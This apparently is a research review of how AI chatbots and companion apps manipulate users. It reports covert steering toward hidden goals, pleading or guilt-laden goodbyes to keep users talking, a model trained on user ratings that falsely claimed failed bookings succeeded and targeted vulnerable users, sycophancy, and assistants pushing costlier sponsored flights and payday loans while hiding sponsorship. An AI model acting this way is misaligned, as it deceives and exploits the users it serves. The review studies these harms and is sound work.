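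Many participants do not seem to have noticed that the model was taking sides. Participants in the policy experiments rated whether the chatbot had been balanced and objective, and their average scores were 3.7 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering, both on the "agree" side of the midpoint.

### Why frequent manipulation may not persuade more people

Suppose a researcher tests two versions of an assistant that promotes Ruth's partner lender. Each version talks with 100 people who initially prefer the credit union, and sends each person five replies. Version A uses a manipulative cue in 150 of its 500 replies, so its propensity is 30%. Version B does so in 45 of 500, or 9%. Afterwards, 40 people in each group prefer the partner lender. In a third group of 100, who only read a one-sided leaflet, 20 people prefer it.

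The odds of switching are 40 to 60 (0.67) with either version and 20 to 80 (0.25) with the leaflet, so both versions have an odds ratio of about 2.7. Version A manipulates people more than three times as often as version B but is no more successful at getting them to switch.

The policy experiments produced a similar pattern. A language model acting as judge searched Gemini's replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet explicit steering flipped 49% of beliefs and non-explicit steering flipped 46%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

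One possible reason is that both versions could use the same arguments, and those arguments accounted for most of the persuasion. Some cues may also make the model less persuasive. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting.

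Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs than non-explicit steering in finance and flipped more beliefs in health, so manipulative cues may have some effect. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy experiments, where they had validated the judge, so it is unclear how much more manipulative the replies were under explicit steering in finance and health.

Even in policy, the propensity figures are approximate. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed even less with lay raters, which suggests that the cues are hard to define.

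Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk with simulated participants. The judge then found cues in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. They attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave, though they could also give the model harsher instructions when no real person would read the replies. Rates from simulated conversations, including those in *CogManip*, may therefore not reflect what real users would see.

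A more basic limitation of the efficacy figures is that they include honest persuasion. Some of the 40 people who switched lenders in the invented example may have done so because they learned that the partner pays out tomorrow, which is a good reason to switch. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". Isolating the effect of manipulation would require another group, who talked with a model that openly argued for one side and used no manipulative cues. Without that group, the experiments show that a chatbot with a hidden goal can move people more than one-sided reading does, but not how much of the difference is due to manipulation.

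It is also hard to know how far the results apply outside the experiment. Crowd-workers with a dollar or two at stake may give in more easily than people making a serious decision, or they may be less vulnerable than someone like Ruth, whose rent is due. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the changes might not have lasted. They also did not test AI companions or the effect of months of accumulated memory.

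Some of these gaps are difficult to close because ethical rules prevent researchers from talking participants into real financial ruin. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which also gave the assistant a hidden incentive, excluded extreme and illegal scenarios and told participants about the incentive at the end. There is some evidence about more harmful choices. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Sabour and others found that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. That fits with Gemini's success under non-explicit steering.

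### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

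One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counted as severe potential for distorting beliefs. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as close enough to "severe".

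According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild potential was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the study's overall rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

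Fewer conversations showed signs that the distortion had happened. In about 1 in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, a user appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice have little reason to tell the chatbot later.

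These are not rates of manipulation. Anthropic's summary says that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and Claude supplies them. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by enthusiastically agreeing with what they already suspected. On Klenk's account, that could still be manipulation if training favoured agreement because people like it. The method would also miss much of what a sponsor might do. For example, a conversation would probably look normal if the assistant calmly listed the partner's loan first.

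Training on user ratings could reinforce this behaviour. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed high when users had acted on false beliefs. Moderate and severe cases became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

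*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the researchers' labels almost as well as the researchers' labels matched one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.

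The results differ from Anthropic's figures mostly because the studies chose conversations differently. Sharma and colleagues sampled ordinary use, whereas Moore and colleagues selected people because they had been harmed. The study by Moore and colleagues can show in detail how such conversations develop, but not how common they are. It also cannot show whether sycophancy caused the delusions, because it had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm.

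Donated conversations have a similar weakness, because the donors decide what to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after discarding very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real life. The transcripts do not include the settings that the platform or user had chosen for the character, so a researcher who found manipulative replies could not tell whether the provider had asked for them.

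Developers have the most complete records, but they also have an interest in the results. Companies testing their own models ran both the largest experiment and the largest log study, although they published unflattering findings in each case. In 2026 Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each, and gave them the right to publish inconvenient results. None of the three chose to study manipulation. To protect users' privacy, the groups saw only the categories Claude had sorted the conversations into and the percentage in each. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

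## How companion apps and chatbots keep users talking

A goodbye is a good point at which to test a companion chatbot for manipulation, because the user has just said they want to leave, and the chatbot's next reply either lets them go or tries to keep them. At other points, researchers can seldom tell from logs of real conversations whether a user wanted to stop talking.

### From revenue to a plea to stay

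The incentive to keep users is easiest to see in apps that carry advertising. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. One, HiWaifu, played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat. Three of the five gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and all five nudged users to come back regularly, for example by sending notifications or having the character express worry about their absence.

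Subscriptions create a weaker incentive to prolong any one conversation. A flat-rate subscriber pays the same for ten minutes as for two hours, and the provider pays for the computing power each extra message uses. Renewals and in-app purchases depend more on the user's attachment. Replika, for example, shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens and has it react happily when the user buys it something.

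A provider can build a commercial goal into a companion's replies through the system prompt, for example by telling the model to sound hurt when a user leaves. It can also train the model on a measure of engagement, such as conversation length. Replies that happen to prolong conversations then become more likely, and over many rounds of training the model learns whichever wording keeps users talking, which might be flattery, guilt or suspense.

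A marketplace could have a similar effect without any training. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot let users publish their own characters, display how popular each one is, and reward the creators of popular characters with in-app currency. If needy characters hold people's attention longer, users' choices alone could make them the most popular. A model that pleads may also be imitating its training text. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell which explanation is correct.

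Rauh and colleagues told the apps' characters that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "please don't go! I value our friendship", while the Linky and Replika characters asked for an explanation. These were single messages, so they do not show how often the characters reply this way.

### A test of 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the same moment on a much larger scale in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first searched conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl" to check whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older general chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with a wellness companion called Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier study of loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye,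 and among the longest the share passed 50%, so the most engaged users are the most likely to give a companion this chance to keep them talking.

The team then said goodbye 200 times to each of six apps. In each chat, GPT-4o played the user for four messages, the app replied to each, and the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list. Two researchers read the apps' replies to the farewells and sorted any manipulation into six tactics. The audit therefore tested the apps in simulated chats, not real users' chats, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells".

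Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras, produced none, which lowers the average for all six to 31%. A companion can therefore do without such replies, but one app is not enough evidence that the provider's business model makes the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so the results may partly reflect how the characters' creators wrote them.

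De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by building their own companion, Jessie, with GPT-4. They ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

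| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages after the goodbye | Average time after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral reply) | "Goodbye and take care" | n/a | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
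| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure comes from the suspenseful reply, after which the number of messages people sent rose by 3.37 from a base of only 0.23. People also stayed 82 seconds longer after that reply, while the other four tactics added between 26 and 47 seconds. These increases are small, but a real companion app can repeat the tactics every night.

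A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that suspense worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The tactic apparently works even before a companion app has built a relationship with the user.

### Anger, curiosity and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, because the effect would be hard to call manipulation if people had stayed for enjoyment. In the second experiment, suspense raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment hardly changed. In the first, anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people complained briefly rather than resuming the conversation. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because people feel little obligation to a chatbot after talking to it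 for 15 minutes.

The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving. Some 43% were polite about it, and the share was similar among those whose companion had just pretended to grab them by the arm. Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave, so the message count overstates how many people the companion persuaded to stay. But a provider that trained its model on message counts would still reward the tactic, because an irritated "I said goodbye" counts as much as a friendly reply.

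The evidence about emotions is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work. Participants rated their feelings from memory after the chat ended, and those ratings were only correlated with their behaviour. The researchers had also told them to say goodbye, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave.

Manipulative goodbyes can also drive customers away. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated their intention to stop using it on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 60 when the companion pressed for an answer, 70 when it pleaded and 74 when it restrained the user. The averages for "You're leaving already?" (48) and suspense (43) did not differ significantly from the average for the neutral reply. If real users react the same way, the fear of losing them should discourage providers from pleading, but not from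 using suspense, which kept people talking longest.

### What training on approval can teach a model

Training a chatbot on users' ratings can make it manipulative even if the provider never tries to lengthen conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes a 2024 simulation by Williams, Carroll and colleagues using Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model. Other language models played users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings over several rounds.

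The model quickly learned harmful behaviour. When simulated users tempted by drugs or violence rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed and users rated the model poorly for reporting the error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The model could also learn to single out susceptible users. Suppose that 1,000 people ask an assistant for support, and 20 of them approve only if it encourages a bad habit. Honest replies to everyone would get 980 thumbs-up, and encouraging everyone would get 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart would get all 1,000, so training rewards it for finding clues that distinguish them. In the simulation, even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background information about their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving nearly everyone else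 appropriate advice. A stored note about Ruth's panic attacks could be a similar clue.

Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect these changes. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of their trips instead.

Williams and colleagues found similar problems in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not test the models with real users, and they acknowledge that some of their scenarios were unrealistic. The simulation shows that a model can learn from approval to target people, but it does not show that any commercial assistant has learned to do so.

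OpenAI soon had a milder version of the problem in a real product. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release an update that made its model too flattering. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company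 released the update based on the users' reactions, but later called that decision wrong and promised to add a sycophancy test.

### Flattery in current models

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether newer models flatter users more, as might be expected if providers kept giving users more of what they approve of. They sent 60 messages from people leaning one way or the other on a decision to each of 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but this tendency has shown no significant upward trend since 2024.

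Providers may already be supplying about as much flattery as users want. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again.

Across 30 decisions, such as how to invest or share money, the ordinary chatbot brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted that it would push people further towards their first inclination. The chatbot favoured each person's own side but apparently still gave them useful information. Making it more sycophantic reduced this benefit, but did not leave people further apart than those who had not used a chatbot.

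This is good evidence against the claim that flattery inevitably makes people more extreme. It is weaker evidence about companions, because participants made separate decisions in one study and had no continuing relationship with the chatbot. Chatbots can also win people over in other ways. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions or showing a personal interest in the user. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

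### Comfort, loneliness and dependence

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study by De Freitas and others in which talking with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking with another person. Feeling heard partly explained the effect. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews similar evidence of short-term relief, but also cites research linking heavy, emotionally dependent use to less human contact and more loneliness, particularly among people with little support from others.

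The same user can benefit from a companion app and struggle to leave it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of them aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. One man said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He had also tried to leave the platform but couldn't, partly because the characters seemed so lifelike. A woman who decided to delete Replika after her exams said its farewell made her second-guess the decision.

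In the most extreme case, a companion on Character.AI threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it. Another user had created the companion and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may not have come from the provider's instructions. Six of the 16 participants had formed their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. When one of them told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

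Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so these accounts cannot show how common such experiences are. Ten of the relationships were ongoing, which is some evidence that people valued them, though they could also have stayed because they were dependent.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes.

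In a four-week study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, could have caused both the longer use and the loneliness. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly during the study. Without a comparison group that used no chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

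The randomised part of the trial suggests that engaging design does not always create dependence. People assigned the more expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. At the same level of use, they were less dependent than text users, although the advantages of voice faded with heavier use.

Kirk and colleagues altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less relationship-seeking, then had 2,028 British adults talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

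Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, people felt less understood, and the month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. The relationship-seeking versions also made people more comfortable sharing personal information, which gives a provider more to exploit commercially.

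Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation that a companion's manner can increase attachment. The 6-point difference in sadness is modest, so it is not evidence of addiction. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth, so a provider would not need to make a companion extremely warm to increase attachment.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less human interaction and, in turn, lower well-being. A short trial that assigns people a companion could easily miss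 a problem that develops over a year in people who sought one out.

### Laws on companion chatbots

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, and a company that receives one is not being accused of breaking the law. Character.ai is the only one of the six apps in the farewell audit that belongs to a company on the list.

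A year later, the FTC opened a separate investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms, Ruberry reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). By mid-October 2026, it had demanded documents about recent safety incidents, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026).

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking with a human, at the start and at least every three hours after that. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

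California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a similar suicide-prevention procedure and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

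Neither law specifically bans manipulative replies to a user's goodbye. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that provision. Disclosure may not help much, since the people who were polite to Jessie knew it was an AI. The three-hour reminder would not appear in a half-hour conversation.

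General consumer law could cover more, because it prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in any product. Chen and Hiniker point to an FTC order against the dating company Match Group, which had used misleading messages about romantic interest to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. A companion's claim that it needs the user might also be deceptive, though a provider could reply that everyone understands it as role play. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. An extra 82 seconds of conversation would hardly count as a substantial injury. Evidence that repeated pleas cause lasting dependence or unwanted payments would make the case much stronger. However, the farewell experiments lasted only minutes, and the four-week trials did not test pleas to stay.

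## How paid promotion changes an assistant's advice

Paid promotion earns a provider money from sellers, a more direct source of income than an AI companion's pleas to stay, which earn money by prolonging the conversation. The provider can show a labelled advertisement beside an answer that the model wrote without regard to the advertiser, or it can let the promotion change the answer itself, so that the user receives an advertisement presented as advice.

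### Routes into an answer

The simplest way to promote a product is through the system prompt, where one sentence can instruct the model to favour a lender. Product ranking is less visible. The provider's software selects and orders the products the model sees, so the model could compare those loans fairly and still never mention a credit union that the software left out. The model can also promote a product by praising it and sounding lukewarm about the rest.

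Promotion can also reach an assistant through text it reads, such as web pages and tool results. The provider may not earn anything from this or know about it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. Only one brand was real, and the models recommended it in all 670 valid trials. In a later test, they added claims of scientific authority, including invented clinical evidence, to an unknown brand's description. The models then recommended that brand 73% of the time, up from about 4%. Claims that stock was running out raised the figure to only 12%. The authority claims had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in customer ratings. But when the descriptions of all nine invented brands included such claims, the models recommended the real brand 94% of the time.

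Ruth can ignore a labelled advertisement below a fair comparison of her two loans, but she can't ignore promotion within the comparison without ignoring the comparison too.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much each kind of promotion changes what people choose. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked, and used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The shop's software marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

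| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

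Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across participants. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, as did only 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its aim.

If shoppers had chosen at random, the figure in the first column would have been about 20%, so putting sponsored books first made little difference, even in a chat. The instruction to persuade led about 34 more out of every 100 shoppers to pick a sponsored book than placement alone did. The five models did not differ significantly.

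The models praised sponsored books enthusiastically almost every time and often linked them to the shopper's stated tastes. They attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model did this, although the researchers did not control which tactics each model used. The models rarely made outright false claims, so checking their facts would have exposed little of the promotion.

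Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, because the model praised sponsored books less and treated the others more evenly. A provider that wanted to avoid detection would therefore give up some sales, but it would still get about 14 more sponsored choices per 100 shoppers than with placement alone.

### Whether the shoppers lost anything

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions of the shop. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasive version and by one point in the search version. Among people who had first chosen to keep their book after talking with a persuasive chatbot, roughly one in seven changed their minds.

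Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. The evidence for this is limited, because in every version of the experiment most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Nobody offered participants the book they would have chosen without the persuasion, so the experiment can't show whether they would have liked that book more.

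The design also made financial harm unlikely. Because the software chose sponsored books at random, they were on average as good and as cheap as the others. Real sponsors have more reason to pay when their product would lose a fair comparison, as the partner lender's 36% loan would. The experiment shows that covert steering can be very effective, which is enough to establish process harm on most accounts. To show outcome harm, an experiment would need a sponsored option that is worse for the user.

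### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) listed seven situations in which a provider's interests conflict with a user's. They tested models from seven families and deliberately made the sponsored option worse.

| Situation | What benefits the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommending the expensive one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
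| The user asks to buy an unsponsored product | Bringing up a sponsored alternative | GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time and Grok-4.1 Fast 100% |
| The user will choose between two products | Lying about them or praising the sponsored one | No model misstated a fact, but Grok-4.1 Fast favoured the sponsored product in 96% of replies that raised it |
| The user might distrust a sponsored suggestion | Hiding the sponsorship | The average rate was 65% |
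| The sponsored product has a flaw, here its price | Hiding the flaw | The average rate was 21% |
| The model can do the task itself | Advertising a paid service | All the models solved the user's maths problem, but Grok-4.1 Fast also advertised a study service 47% of the time |
| The sponsor's service would probably harm the user | Recommending it | Nine of ten models did so at least 60% of the time |

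In the main test, the model was the assistant on a website that sold flights. Its system prompt included a request to favour three sponsoring airlines, for example "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $699. Grok-4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

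The prompt also gave clues about the customer's wealth, such as whether they worked as a neurosurgeon or in a warehouse. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of apparently wealthy customers and 49% of apparently poorer ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 65% and 8%. The paper's introduction gives 74% and 27% for that model, but those figures don't fit the model's reported average of 37%.

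Wu and colleagues analysed this behaviour with a formula for the log-odds that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

log-odds = α + β × (c₁ − c₂) / w + γ × r × c₂

Here c₁ is the price of the unsponsored flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the company's commission rate. A high α means the model favours the sponsor by default. A high β means it responds to the customer's loss as a share of their wealth, and a high γ means it responds to the company's commission. An extra $700 is 70% of the wealth of someone who has $1,000, but only 0.35% for someone who has $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's loss, and fewer responded consistently to the commission.

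A replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. When the customer's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight about 80 percentage points more often. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% had almost no effect. Maier and colleagues' claim that the two studies' baselines agree is less well supported, because they appear to compare log-odds of 0.81 (a probability of 69%) with a probability of 86% in the original.

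The flights were comparable, so the neurosurgeon would get nothing for the extra $700, even if the money matters less to someone that wealthy. An assistant with months of stored conversations would have far better clues about a customer's wealth than a job title. Some models treated poorer customers worse. When customers had already chosen an unsponsored flight, Llama-4 Maverick with reasoning enabled mentioned the expensive alternative to 53% of poorer customers and 31% of wealthy ones.

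### The loan test

The last situation in the table closely resembles Ruth's. The system prompt named two payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, and instructed the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The user described a money problem, such as being a few hundred dollars short with rent due in a few days. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of replies, and the other nine models did so in at least 60%.

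In some ways this result is more worrying than the flight test. A model that recommended the cheap flight was going against its instructions. In the loan test, the model was allowed to promote the lenders only when this helped the user, so it could follow its instructions without ever mentioning them.

Maier and colleagues report even higher rates: 958 of 1,000 replies from ten open-weight models and all 200 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. But their software counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would count a reply that warned the user to avoid payday loans. They estimate that such errors affected fewer than 2% of replies, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to establish a rate that low. The true rates may therefore be lower than reported.

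### What users notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied whether people notice promotion they have not been told to expect. They built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their messages and worked relevant products into its replies. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some received no advertisements, some received unlabelled ones, and some received advertisements marked by a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

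In the groups shown advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. Some thought the links were references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only about four people clicked it. Many more questioned the chatbot about the advertisements or asked it to remove them. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

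Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none, but rated it lower when the advertisements were labelled. Each group had only about 30 people, and the chatbot advertised whenever a product was remotely relevant, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial service. The ratings do suggest that a provider could gain trust by leaving advertisements unlabelled and lose it by labelling them.

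The bookshop experiment used a stronger disclosure, with a warning in advance as well as labels, and still found no significant drop in sponsored choices. This doesn't prove that disclosure is useless, because the observed drop was 5.7 points and, with samples of about 400, the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 12-point drop to a 1-point rise. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Some participants may have seen the labels and reported no bias because they thought the chatbot had been honest about its sponsors. Even so, more than half chose a sponsored book, compared with about a fifth expected by chance.

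People can learn from a label that a seller paid, but not what the chatbot left out or played down about the alternatives. If Ruth saw "Sponsored" beside the partner lender's name, she would know to be careful, but not that the credit union charges a third of the interest.

### What users and websites can do

Maier and colleagues tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a short request to their message in the flight test.

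| Request | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

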